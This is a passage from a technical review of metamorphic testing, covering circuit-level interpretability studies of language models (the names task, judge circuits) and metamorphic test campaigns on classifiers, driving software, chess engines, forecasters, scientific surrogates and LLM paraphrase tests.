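The overlap within groups is a useful control, and Sun's study of addition had no comparable one. A circuit found from a single prompt is noisy, but noise alone should reduce the overlap everywhere, not just between templates. The evidence is weaker for the names task in GPT-2 small, where even circuits of 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the model's edges, didn't meet the researchers' own standard of faithfulness.

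Wu and colleagues conclude that nobody may ever find a complete circuit for a task, because people can express the same task in endlessly many templates. They suggest defining a task as the set of inputs that engage the same circuit, which is close to the definition of a regime.

### Whether the answers stayed correct

A change of circuit is a hidden regime change only if it doesn't show in the answers. It didn't show in the example above, where GPT-2 small gave the right verb form more probability than the wrong one in both sentences, by 35 percentage points for the senators and 12 for the teachers.

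Wu and colleagues also say that the model favours the wrong answer only in "very rare cases". But they checked how far the model's preference moves when the noun changes between singular and plural. Suppose a model prefers plural verbs by 40 points after a plural noun and by 10 points after a singular one. Its preference has moved 30 points in the right direction, but it still prefers the wrong verb after the singular noun. So their remark doesn't establish that nearly all the answers were correct.

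Published figures for GPT-2 small on the names task vary widely. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that the model is nearly perfect when scored by comparing the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that the model prefers the right name to the wrong one only 57% of the time, and ranks it first among all possible tokens 13% of the time. The first and third papers both compare the two names, so the scoring rule can't explain the whole gap, and the prompts probably differ too. Anyone looking for a hidden regime change should therefore check the model's answer to every prompt instead of relying on published accuracy.

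Many of the agreement templates also aren't paraphrases of each other, since a sentence about senators and television doesn't mean the same as one about teachers and a parent. A tester can still build metamorphic relations from them. For example, adding "next to the pens" after "The book" shouldn't change the verb from singular to plural. In the names task, changing "Ann and Joe" to "Joe and Ann" in the first clause shouldn't change who receives the drink.

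Swapping the names gives the best example of a hidden change. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced circuits for individual prompts that the models answered correctly. Their method identifies which earlier components caused an attention head to focus on a particular word, and through what signals. It needs only one run of the model and no patching. In GPT-2 small, the circuits depended strongly on the order of the names. Prompts formed distinct clusters, and the same heads received different signals in different clusters, so the model was in effect identifying the right name in different ways. Pythia-160M was more sensitive to small changes in wording.

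On these prompts, the relation holds even though the circuit changes. To detect the change, a relation would have to compare more than the answers, such as their probabilities.

### One judgment and two answer formats

Developers often use one language model to grade the output of another. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) looks for the circuits behind such grades in five open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The models judged whether a sentence was grammatical, whether one sentence followed from another, how similar two sentences were, how helpful a response was and how positive a review was. They gave each judgment in two formats, a rating from 1 to 5 and a label such as "Yes" or "No".

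In one case, Gemma-3-12B was given two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. It rated their similarity at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The metamorphic relation is that the yes-or-no answer should agree with the rating.

Since 3 is the middle of the scale, this is a violation only if the tester has decided beforehand that a 3 counts as similar. A relation that compares two pairs of sentences doesn't need such a cutoff. If the model rates one pair as more similar than another, it shouldn't label the first pair dissimilar and the second similar.

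For each task, Feldhus and colleagues found one circuit for ratings and one for labels. They call the shared part of the two circuits the Latent Evaluator and the format-specific parts the Task Formatters. Of the 17 attention heads in the two circuits for grammar in Gemma-3-12B, three were shared, nine were used only for ratings and five only for labels. Across the models, the Latent Evaluator lay mostly in the middle and late layers, and the Task Formatters acted near the output.

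On their account, the shared part forms a judgment on a continuous scale, and a formatter then turns that judgment into "3" or "No". If the two formatters use different thresholds, one judgment can produce two conflicting answers.

### What the ablation and transfer tests support

Two circuits from one model usually share some components, so the overlap alone doesn't show that the shared components produce the judgments. Feldhus and colleagues tested this by ablating every shared component and then asking the models general-knowledge questions. Because removing any large part of a network damages it, they also ablated random sets of components of the same size for comparison.

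In four of the five models, removing the shared part harmed general knowledge less than removing random components did, in 19 of 20 comparisons. The harm could still be severe. Qwen2.5-7B's score on clinical questions fell from 78% to 48%, though random removal lowered it further, to about 20%. Gemma-3-12B, the model in the lake example, was the exception. Its clinical score fell to 18% from 79%, compared with 56% after random removal, so the model uses its shared part for much more than judging.

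In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced the signals on the shared edges, one edge after another, with signals from a prompt that called for the opposite rating, and the models' judgments eventually collapsed. This is good evidence that the edges carry the judgment, but some collapse was to be expected because the replacement signals came from an opposite case.

The transfer test is more direct. The researchers saved the state of the shared part while a model was rating one text highly, then inserted it into a run where the model would normally have answered "No" about a different text. If the shared part holds the judgment in a form that both formatters can use, the answer should flip to "Yes".

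In Qwen2.5-7B, it flipped at least 99% of the time on four tasks and 66% of the time on reviews. In the other four models, only two of the 19 combinations of model and task had flip rates above 50%, and one of those rates was based on only 12 cases. Eleven were below 10%. The combination in the lake example, sentence similarity in Gemma-3-12B, had a rate of exactly 50%.

Feldhus and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the formatters. For instance, when a task has three competing labels, the inserted judgment may raise the probability of several of them without making "Yes" or its equivalent the most likely answer. They acknowledge that failures could also arise because the shared part's activity itself depends on the format.

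Another of their experiments makes that second explanation more plausible. They calculated the direction in which the shared part's activity moves between low and high ratings on one task, then added it to the model's activity on another. Adding the direction from grammar ratings raised Qwen2.5-7B's average rating on the inference task from 2.75 to 4.94. But when they added the direction from yes-or-no questions about similarity while the models were rating similarity, none of the five models' average ratings rose by more than half a point, and some fell. The rating formatter had responded to directions from other rating tasks, so it is unlikely to be the only cause. The two formats may use the same components but encode the judgment in them differently. Franco and colleagues found something similar across languages: models reused components but often sent different signals through them.

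The claim that the core judgment stays the same is therefore well supported for Qwen2.5-7B. For Gemma-3-12B, it is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence is mixed.

### Opposite mistakes about the procedure

A tester who infers the model's procedure from its answers could make opposite mistakes in these two studies. The relation holds when the names are swapped, so the tester would wrongly conclude that the model found the name the same way both times. With the judges, the relation fails, and the tester might conclude that the model evaluated the text differently, when it may have formed one judgment and reported it in two inconsistent ways.

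The second mistake depends partly on what counts as the procedure. If the procedure includes the formatter, it did change, and the violation arose where it changed. But even a consistent judge would need different final steps to write "4" and "Yes", so changing formatters to suit the request is normal, and only a mismatch between the formatters is a problem.

Recording probabilities would help to separate the two. When the most likely rating is 3, the probability-weighted average could be 2.6 or 3.4, and "No" would be less surprising at 2.6. Feldhus and colleagues compared both kinds of rating with human judgments on three of their tasks. The weighted average agreed with the human judgments better than the most likely rating did in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task.

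### Why the judge circuits survive rewording

Feldhus and colleagues also reworded the rating prompts and traced the circuits again. A mild rewording turned the question "how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" into an instruction to rate the sentence's grammatical acceptability. A stronger version also renamed the labels in the prompt, for example from "Sentence" to "Input". As a baseline, they split the original data into random halves and compared the circuits from each half. The table gives the percentage overlaps for the top 100 edges.

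| Model and task | Two halves of the data | Reworded instruction | Labels renamed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 75.6 | 67.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 75.2 | 59.6 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, inference | 61.7 | 74.0 | 48.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 34.9 | 56.2 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 77.2 | 59.4 | 45.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, inference | 64.8 | 53.6 | 43.1 |

The averages are about 65%, 62% and 42%. Rewording the instruction changes the circuit about as much as drawing new data does, and renaming the labels changes it more. The comparison slightly understates the effect of rewording, because each half contains less data and should give a noisier circuit. Even so, all three figures are far above the near-zero overlap between the two groups of agreement templates.

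Results from Rai and colleagues suggest that size explains only part of the gap, although even the smaller of these two judges has more than 50 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Using one method on both small and large models, they wrote variants of the names task that differed in syntax, complexity or the kind of names, and checked whether the circuit from one variant worked on another. Of the seven pairs of variants tested in each model, the number whose circuits worked in both directions was zero in GPT-2 small, one in Llama-3.1-8B and two in Qwen2.5-7B. Each model also had at least one pair in which neither circuit worked on the other variant.

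The results also depend on the task. When the models only had to continue a repeated sequence, all nine of Rai and colleagues' pairs worked in both directions, including the three in GPT-2 small. Across all tasks and models, 43 of 136 pairs worked in both directions, 86 worked in only one and seven in neither. Wu and colleagues also found higher overlaps on a coding task, in which small models had to close a piece of text with the matching quotation mark. The average overlap between templates was 0.37 in one ordinary model and 0.31 in a comparable model with most of its parameters set to zero, so forcing the model to be sparse didn't merge its circuits.

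The discovery method strongly affects which edges end up in a circuit. When Feldhus and colleagues traced the same judgments with a close relative of their method, the two sets of edges overlapped by only 42% on average. A less similar method, which was practical to run on only ten pairs of prompts, gave overlaps of 2–3% with their own. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) gives one reason for this instability. Every method scores edges from a limited number of inputs and then applies a cut-off, so a tiny change in score can move an edge in or out of the circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits for one task in GPT-2 small changed with the researchers' analytic choices, although they were more stable than random sets of the same size.

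Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare. The template groups themselves are less likely to be an artifact of the method, because Franco and colleagues also found clusters using a very different technique.

The small models' circuits also have more in common than the agreement results suggest. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) compared seven circuits in GPT-2 small for the names task, each with 500 edges. One came from a single prompt, five from other prompts and one from an average over 1,000 prompts. Sixty-six edges appeared in all seven. In a wider comparison the average overlap was about 0.3, which for two circuits of 500 edges means about 230 shared edges. The other prompts, which Wu and Barez call paraphrases, were different examples from the same dataset, with different names and details.

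They also found a prompt whose own circuit failed to reproduce the model's answer, while circuits from some other prompts succeeded. In such a case, the two circuits differ because of an error in the search, and the model may have processed both prompts the same way. Feldhus and colleagues averaged their scores over a hundred or more pairs of texts, which removes much of this error. But averaging can also hide real differences, as when a single circuit covered both addition and the box questions.

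The rest of the clash most likely arises because the two studies changed different things. The agreement templates alter the sentence the model has to analyse and move the noun that controls the verb. Feldhus and colleagues reworded only the request, not the judged text. They also found each circuit by comparing good and bad texts under the same request, so components that merely process the request should largely cancel out. Researchers could test this explanation by rewording the judged texts, for instance from active to passive, and checking whether the judge circuits still overlap as much.

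### Combining a relation with circuit comparison

None of these studies sorted its prompts by whether a metamorphic relation held. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* comes closest, comparing GPT-2 small's internal activity on names prompts it gets right with its activity on those it gets wrong. A combined test would compare the model's circuits on prompt pairs that violate a relation with its circuits on pairs that satisfy it.

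The names task in GPT-2 small would be a good place to start. The model makes enough mistakes that swapping the names produces some violations, and its circuits are known to depend on name order. The tester would run both versions of each prompt, record whether the answer changed, and find a circuit for each version.

Edge overlap would be a poor way to decide whether two circuits differ. In Rai and colleagues' study, the median overlap was 0.45 for pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other variant and 0.54 for pairs in which both did. The senators and teachers circuits overlapped by only 0.126, yet the teachers circuit favoured the right verb in the senators sentence, although the senators circuit favoured the wrong verb in the teachers sentence. A better test would run each prompt on the other's circuit and measure the loss in performance. The tester would count two circuits as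 different only if the loss was larger than for prompts with the same name order.

Suppose the tester ran 500 pairs and got these invented results:

| | Circuits differ | Circuits alike |
|---|---|---|
| Relation fails | 30 | 20 |
| Relation holds | 90 | 360 |

The circuits differ more often in the violating pairs (60%) than in the others (20%), so a violation is evidence of a change. But a tester who saw only the answers would have found just 30 of the 120 changes, and would also have flagged 20 pairs whose circuits did not differ.

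Violating pairs are also harder to measure, because they tend to involve prompts on which the model barely prefers one answer. The usual faithfulness score divides by the size of the model's preference shift, so it can be badly wrong when that shift is close to zero. Wu and colleagues describe a prompt whose circuit was 0.267 away from a perfect score with 31 edges, and about 80 away with more edges. Without a correction, violating pairs could appear to have unusual circuits only because the model was unsure. Testers can correct for this by comparing pairs with similar margins between the two answers, or by using the loss in performance without dividing it.

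A difference between the two groups would only be a correlation. To test whether the change of circuit causes the violations, the tester could patch the state of the differing components from the source run into the follow-up run and see whether the original answer returns. Patching the same number of other components would be a control.

Feldhus and colleagues transferred a judge's assessment of one text into a question about another. A tester could instead take a single text on which the rating and the label conflict, and insert the shared part's state from the rating run into the yes-or-no run. If the label then agrees with the rating, the shared part probably computed something different in the two runs. If the conflict remains, the formatters are the more likely cause, provided that the same transfer can change the label in other cases.

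## Test campaigns on classifiers, driving software, game players and scientific models

Testers who see only a system's inputs and outputs can run far more tests than researchers who trace circuits. Since 2008 they have tested classifiers, driving software, chess engines, forecasting systems and simulators of rivers and air. Almost all of these testers were looking for faults, not regime boundaries.

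Their results can still help find a boundary if they show where in input space the violations occurred. A pooled violation rate of 5% could mean that one input in twenty fails in every region, or that every input fails in one small region and none fails elsewhere.

### From classifiers to driverless cars

In early work on programs that learn from data, Christian Murphy and colleagues (2008) listed six changes to a data set whose effects a tester can often predict: adding a constant to the numbers, multiplying them by a constant, reordering them, inverting them, adding an item and removing an item. They applied the list to programs that rank items and to one that detects network intrusions. Xiaoyuan Xie and colleagues (2011) wrote relations for two classifiers (programs that assign items to categories) in the free software package Weka. One relation was that adding an attribute that carries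 no information shouldn't change a prediction. They found real faults in Weka, and by planting faults of their own, they showed that a normal accuracy score on held-out data doesn't rule out such faults.

Many of these relations change the training data, so the program trains a new model for the follow-up input. A violation is then a difference between two models, and it can't be used to locate a boundary inside either of them.

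In DeepTest (2018), Yuchi Tian and colleagues tested trained models that steer a car from camera images. Their metamorphic relation was that adding rain, fog or blur to an image should leave the steering angle about the same. Since several angles may be safe, they set the tolerance in proportion to the model's ordinary error. They found thousands of violations in three models that had done well in a public contest. They also looked for images that activated new neurons, to exercise different parts of the network's logic. This is close to searching for new regimes, though differences in active neurons are too common to mark a regime boundary by themselves.

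Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun (2019) tested the part of Apollo, Baidu's driverless-car software, that finds obstacles in laser scans. They added random points to a scan, outside the area where the car drives. Their relation was that these points should never make an obstacle inside the area disappear. They compared 1,000 pairs of scans for each number of added points. The software lost an obstacle in 2.7% of pairs with 10 added points, 12.1% with 100 and 33.5% with 1,000.

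In this early graded series, the violation rate grows much more slowly than it would if every stray point had the same small, independent chance of hiding an obstacle in any scan. Under that assumption, the 2.7% rate at 10 points would imply about 24% at 100 points and 94% at 1,000. Perhaps some scenes are far more fragile than others, and each rate combines both kinds. Sorting the violations by scene, for example by how far away the obstacle was, would test this. Three levels, each ten times the last, are too few to show whether the rate climbs smoothly or jumps.

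### Chess engines that outplay their testers

If a chess engine plays better than any human, nobody can check its evaluation of a position. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed testing such systems with relations that a beginner can verify.

They tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. It scores a position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). The table gives the share of positions on which two scores that should have matched differed by more than 0.1, and the share on which they differed by more than 0.5.

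| Relation: the score should survive | Positions | Gap above 0.1 | Gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotating or mirroring a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| playing the engine's own recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| swapping White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Contradictions are rarely large, but some are severe. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%.

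The columns show how badly the engine contradicted itself. Comparing the rows doesn't show which kinds of position are more prone to contradictions, because the relation changes along with the region. The boards without pawns are artificial, with eight pieces each, while the others are middle-game positions from master games. Each artificial board also had seven chances to fail, because Fluri and colleagues applied seven rotations and reflections and kept the largest gap. The 6.1% could be due to the relation, the unfamiliar boards or the extra chances.

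The tests of Leela included only one proper graded series, which varied how many positions the engine examined before answering. The share of recommended moves with a gap above 0.1 fell from 32.9% with a single position to 7.7% with 100, 2.6% with 400 and 0.5% with 3,200. From 100 upwards, the points lie close to a straight line on a log-log plot, so there is no sign of a step. Plotting the same share against a feature of the input, such as the number of pieces left, would be a search for a regime boundary.

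To find more of the rare failures, the researchers also used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the boards with the largest contradictions, then mixes and alters them. Among 50,000 boards, it raised the share with a gap above 0.5 from 0.05% to between 0.2% and 0.5%. This kind of search concentrates on regions where violations cluster, so it is attractive for finding small regimes. However, its violation rate doesn't apply to ordinary inputs, and the researchers counted the failures without mapping them.

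Stockfish, using its own neural network and set to play at Leela's strength, violated the player-swapping relation by more than 0.1 on 15.3% of positions. Fluri and colleagues warn that the two engines' scores aren't directly comparable, because Stockfish more readily scores a position as a certain win. Still, the relation that Leela violated least was among those that Stockfish violated most, so a relation that reveals little about one system may be useful for testing another.

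Their legal experiments come closer to reporting a location. One model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. When the researchers paraphrased a randomly chosen fact, the prediction flipped only when the model's original estimate was close to 50%. As with tied prompts, such a flip is weak evidence of a new procedure. When they paraphrased the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped, compared with 7% of its "violation" predictions.

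### Forecasts that contradict each other

Forecasts pose a similar problem, since nobody knows the right answer until the event happens. Fluri and colleagues wrote 380 questions, with 1,220 variants, for two OpenAI models. GPT-4 had strong violations on 11% of questions paired with their opposites, 12.5% of paraphrased questions and 16% of series that can only move one way, such as a sprint record over time. It also had strong violations on 59% of tests of Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A. Repeating identical questions showed that randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong violations.

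Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended this to ten relations and measured each violation as a betting loss. If a model gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the guaranteed profit from betting against it is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

This is zero when p + q = 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give about 0.01, while 0.89 and 0.01 give about 0.057, although both sums differ from 1 by 0.1. The measure penalises an error more when the forecasts are near certainty. V can therefore rise as a graded series moves from even chances towards near-certain events, even if the sums get no further from 1.

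Whether consistency tracks accuracy depends on what one compares. Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters using the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). Over all ten relations, inconsistency correlated with the Brier score at 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. The correlations for single relations varied much more. The rule P(A)P(B given A) = P(A and B) gave 0.69 to 0.92, while under the betting measure the rule for opposites gave 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on the other.

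Later models show the same tendency. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the chances that a share price would move by various amounts. The models' consistency and accuracy rankings had a correlation of 0.91. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of the tested models did very well on two simple checks, so results also depend on how demanding the relations are. Correlations across models mostly show that better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, and they can't show where in input space a given model becomes unreliable.

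For that, the comparison has to stay within one model. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, did this with seven recent models and the law of total probability:

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X given z)

For example, X could be that a report is true, and z could be whether its source is careful or careless. Each model estimated every term in a separate conversation, and Potash compared its direct answer for X with the sum. In every model, larger gaps between the two went with larger errors, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be near the truth.

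Potash also broke the gaps down by kind of question. On artificial items that stated every probability, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055 in log-odds, or about 1.4 percentage points near 50%. The largest gaps came from claims made up of several linked sub-claims, with evidence given only in words such as "usually". On these, the average gap was 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Verbal evidence alone doesn't explain these gaps, because the same models had gaps of only 0.075 and 0.110 on verbal questions about faulty machines. A regime change would produce this kind of contrast, with a relation that nearly holds in one region and fails in another, but so could a single procedure that performs poorly on harder questions.

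Potash separated noise from lasting contradictions by asking some questions in three wordings. Gemini and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, 0.26, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, while Gemini's often kept the same sign. A boundary search needs gaps that persist across wordings.

Making forecasts consistent doesn't reliably make them accurate. A forecaster that always answers 50% satisfies the rules for opposites and paraphrases. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, neither accuracy nor consistency on untargeted relations reliably improved. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, used a language model to reconcile related forecasts from GPT-5.1. This removed the contradictions but made the Brier score 4% worse. A model they trained for the task, which was also given the reasoning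 behind each forecast, removed more than 80% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9%. So a model may be consistently wrong across a stretch of a graded series that shows no violations.

### When the relation itself stops applying

Unlike the rules of probability, which hold for every question, relations for scientific models usually hold only under certain physical conditions. A violation outside those conditions can therefore be mistaken for a regime boundary.

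Peter Reichert and colleagues (2024) tested models that predict river flow from weather data. Some were neural networks and others were conventional models built from simple equations for water storage and flow. They raised the rainfall or the temperature and checked whether the flow responded as a hydrologist would expect. The neural networks fitted past records better, but their responses sometimes went against expectations, and even the direction of the response could depend on the training data. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* that Reichert's team sorted passes and failures by the elevation of the river basin, and informally set aside basins where uncertainty in the weather data dominated the response.

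Snow makes a river's response to warming depend on elevation. In a warm lowland basin, extra heat mainly increases evaporation, so the river should carry less water. In a cold mountain basin, it also turns snowfall into rain and melts the snow earlier, so winter flow can rise. If a tester uses the relation that warming should never raise winter flow and tests basins in order of increasing elevation, violations will start at roughly the height where snow becomes important. Even a perfect model that used a single procedure throughout would produce these violations, because the rivers themselves respond differently.

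Li and colleagues give each test two scores. One measures how far the outputs depart from the metamorphic relation, and the other measures how far the input lies outside the conditions under which the relation should hold. They blame the model only when the outputs clearly break a relation that applies.

The main example is a neural network that simulates fluid flowing past a cylinder on a mesh of points. If a tester turns the channel upside down, the predicted flow should turn upside down too. The model broke this relation in all 180 tests, which covered six trained versions and three recorded flows. But the cylinder sat 7.2 millimetres off-centre, and some mesh points had no exact mirror image. The second score was D = m/(m + 1), where m is the worst mismatch between a reflected point and the mesh, divided by the typical distance between neighbouring points. Here m was about 1 and D was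 0.51, so the relation didn't strictly apply.

Li and colleagues then built a symmetrical mesh, for which D is practically zero. The model also failed all 18 tests there, so the model itself is at fault. The symmetrical channel had no cylinder and was unlike the training data, so the size of the error is a poor guide to the model's performance in normal use. D also has a different meaning for each relation, and the researchers warn against comparing its values across relations.

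In the cylinder flow, the fluid keeps a constant density, so as much volume must enter any small region as leaves it. This rule is false for a second system, the flow around an aircraft wing near the speed of sound, because the air is compressed. In the researchers' data, the density typically varied by a factor of 2.25 across the field. Their method rejects the rule before testing the model. A tester who applied the rule anyway at increasing air speeds would see violations grow as compression became important, and could report a regime boundary in a model that was correctly following the physics.

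Measurement can also create false violations. On the coarse cylinder mesh, even the reference data failed the volume rule. This may be because the formula for checking the rule is only approximate, or because the simulation that produced the data broke the rule. The researchers therefore did not test the rule directly, and only checked that the model's predictions broke it by no more than 1.5 times as much as the reference data did.

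They also planted faults of increasing severity, including one that set the sideways velocity to zero at a growing share of mesh points. Renumbering the points shouldn't change the flow, and this relation exposed the fault in all six versions of the model at every share up to 99%. At 100%, no relation exposed it in any version. Renumbering changed which points the partial fault hit, because it picked them by number, but the complete fault hit every point. Zero sideways velocity also stays the same when the flow is turned upside down. Violations can therefore stop abruptly when a fault is at its worst, so their disappearance as severity increases doesn't mean that the model has returned to a sound procedure.

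### Relations as code and failures by stage

*Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, 2023) introduces NOMOS, a language for writing properties that involve several runs of a model. The "k" is the number of runs. A specification states which inputs qualify, runs the model on them, and states what must be true of the outputs. Software then turns the specification into a test program.

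One test checks models that rate how likely a person is to reoffend. It adds between one and ten felonies to a person's record, skips the case if the total exceeds 20, and requires that the predicted risk doesn't fall. Another test plays a simulated moon landing ten times from a given start and ten times from an easier one, with matching random events, and requires at least as many successes from the easier start.

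Christakis and colleagues wrote 32 properties for models that handle records, images, speech, hotel reviews and simulated control tasks, and ran 5,000 tests of each property. Of the 32 properties, 26 were violated by at least one model. The number of violations depended heavily on the kind of model. When a person's misdemeanours increased, a neural network predicted a lower risk in about 620 of the 5,000 tests, while a decision tree trained on the same data never did.

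The condition on inputs partly serves the purpose of Li's second score, but it only accepts or rejects a case. The test program also had the number of felonies each person started with and the number it added, but the published counts pool every combination. Breaking down the same 5,000 tests by those two numbers would show where the prediction goes wrong.

Other software consists of several models in a chain, and a violation at the end doesn't show which model caused it. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) describes a method that checks relations at every stage. The main example is a system that inspects railway images. A detector finds objects, and if one is a speed sign, for instance, it passes that part of the image to a model that reads the speed limit. The method runs the system on the original image and a corrupted copy, records which models each run used, and compares their outputs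 stage by stage. A model's failure score is the share of failed tests in which that model broke its own relation.

The method also counts a failure if a model takes part in only one of the two runs. For example, if fog hides the sign from the detector, the speed-limit reader never starts. A log of the stages then shows directly that the pipeline followed a different path, with no need to infer this from the final answer. For systems built this way, such a log is much better evidence of a regime change than a violation rate.

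Chowdhury and D'Souza describe the scores as correlations, not proof of cause. An early stage can make a small error that satisfies its own relation but causes a later stage to violate its relation. By their formula, the scores for each kind of corruption should also add up to 1 across the models, but the published totals range from 0.10 to 1.05. The detector has higher scores than the models it feeds, but the scores don't reliably measure how much each model contributed to the failures.

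### Where the violations fell

Most of these campaigns report how often a relation failed, or how badly, with little about where.

| Study | Results broken down by | Place in input space |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Sun | number of stray points | yes, at three levels |
| Reichert and colleagues | elevation of the basin | yes |
| Potash | kind of question and of evidence | yes, but in groups with no natural order |
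| Andrews and Sarkar | model, prompt and days ahead | partly |
| Fluri and colleagues | relation, size of gap and search effort | no, for chess |
| Paleka and colleagues | relation and forecaster | no |
| Li and colleagues | relation, model and severity of planted fault | only whether the relation applies |
| Christakis and colleagues | property and model | no |
| Chowdhury and D'Souza | stage and type of corruption | by type, not by severity |

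The series by Andrews and Sarkar runs from one to four days ahead, but the instructions change along with the questions. Models told to think three days ahead gave more consistent forecasts for the next day than models told to think two days ahead. A sudden change in the series could therefore come from the opening instruction.

None of these studies ran a change-point search along its inputs, though some of the data would allow one. Fluri and colleagues published their chess positions with the engine's scores, so anyone could sort them by the number of pieces left and look for a jump. The choice of relation would matter. Playing the recommended move should leave the score only roughly unchanged, and the permitted difference grows towards the end of a game, so a rise there might come from the relation rather than the engine. Playing the only legal move avoids this problem because it leaves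 the true value exactly the same at every stage. About 1,600 positions broke that relation by more than 0.1, which may be enough to find a large jump.

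## Paraphrase and other relations tested on language models

By April 2026, researchers had published at least 93 studies that combine metamorphic testing with language models. Zheng and colleagues, who surveyed them, count 70 that test language models or systems built on them, and 34 that use language models to help create or run the tests. (Eleven do both.)

Of the 70 studies, 63 address a particular practical problem or application, such as invented facts, bias, sensitivity to rewording or faulty code. Forty-three serve at least one of four broader aims: verifying that a model is consistent, validating its answers against the outside world, comparing models, and understanding how a model works and where it fails.

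Studies that aim to understand a model come closest to looking for regimes. In one, De Koning and colleagues gave models buggy programs to repair, then rewrote the programs without changing what they do. According to Zheng and colleagues, performance fell further on programs whose text the models could predict more easily. This suggests the models had seen those programs in training and partly remembered the repairs. If so, the relation helped separate two procedures, recalling a repair and working one out.

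Chan and Keung tested models that rate the quality of posts on Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, and looked for regions of input where the relations never fail. But Zheng and colleagues describe no study that changes an input step by step to find where violations begin.

### Half a million tests on three models

Cho and colleagues ran one of the largest campaigns. They searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated relations for language tasks, and catalogued 191 relations. They then ran 36 of these in about 561,000 tests on three models, all from 2023 or 2024: GPT-4, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, and Hermes 2, a modified version of an open Mistral model. The models had four tasks:

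- answering questions about a passage
- judging whether one sentence implies another
- rating how positive a text is
- naming the relationship between two people or things in a text

The overall violation rate was 18%. Among models, it was lowest for GPT-4 (14%) and highest for Hermes 2 (21%). Among tasks, it ranged from 12% on questions about a passage to 32% on naming relationships. The rate varied far more between relations, as this selection shows.

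| Change to the input | Expected output | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | same | 10% |
| adding spaces | same | 12% |
| inserting words | same | 17% |
| paraphrasing | same | 17% |
| replacing characters at random | same | 23% |
| removing keywords | different | 39% |
| swapping the two sides of a one-way relationship | opposite | 80% |

The first row measures noise. When the models received the same input twice, their answers failed to match 10% of the time. With inserted words, the mismatch rate was 17% on the same mix of tasks, so the insertions probably account for only about seven percentage points. This estimate is rough because repeated answers to the follow-up inputs may differ more or less often. For paraphrases, subtracting 10 points would probably underestimate the effect. Those tests included a larger share of the two tasks with the fewest violations, so their noise was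 probably below 10%.

The last row concerns relationships such as parent and child. If a model labels Ann as Bob's parent, it should label Bob as Ann's child when the names are swapped. Cho and colleagues list this among the relations with many violations and few false alarms, so the weakness is probably real. But this relation fails too often to help locate a boundary. Another relation requires that if A implies B and B implies C, then A doesn't contradict C. It fails too rarely to help, with a violation rate that rounded to 0%.

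The datasets came with human labels, so Cho and colleagues could also check whether the source answer was right. In about 53% of tests, the source answer was right and the relation held. In about 10%, the source answer was wrong and the relation failed. In 11%, the relation failed even though the source answer was right, which usually points to a mistake on the follow-up input.

In the remaining 27%, the source answer was wrong but the relation still held. The relations therefore failed in only 10 of every 37 tests with a wrong source answer. Cho and colleagues suggest that a model that gets the source wrong often gets the follow-up wrong in a similar way. Such shared mistakes can also hide a change of procedure.

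### Where the false alarms come from

Cho and colleagues then examined a sample of violations by hand, with up to three from each combination of model, task and relation. They judged 62% of the sample to be real faults. The paper gives the sample size as both 937 and 967. Because rare kinds of violation count as much as common ones in this sample, the share of real faults among all violations could be higher or lower.

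*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), which describes the software behind the tests, gives an example of a real fault. GPT-4o had to say what features glaciers form, using only a passage which states that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque. The passage doesn't contain the answer, so GPT-4o correctly answered "unknown". When the tester added random spaces, the model answered "cirque".

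The most common false alarms came from faulty edits to the input. A program meant to misspell one word changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?", so a reader could reasonably fail to understand the question. An edit can also cause a false alarm by changing too little when the relation expects a different answer.

Some edits can be made without changing the correct answer in one task but not in another. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about buildings doesn't change the answer, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review can justifiably raise its rating. Hermes 2 also generated the paraphrases and other complex edits, including those used in its own tests.

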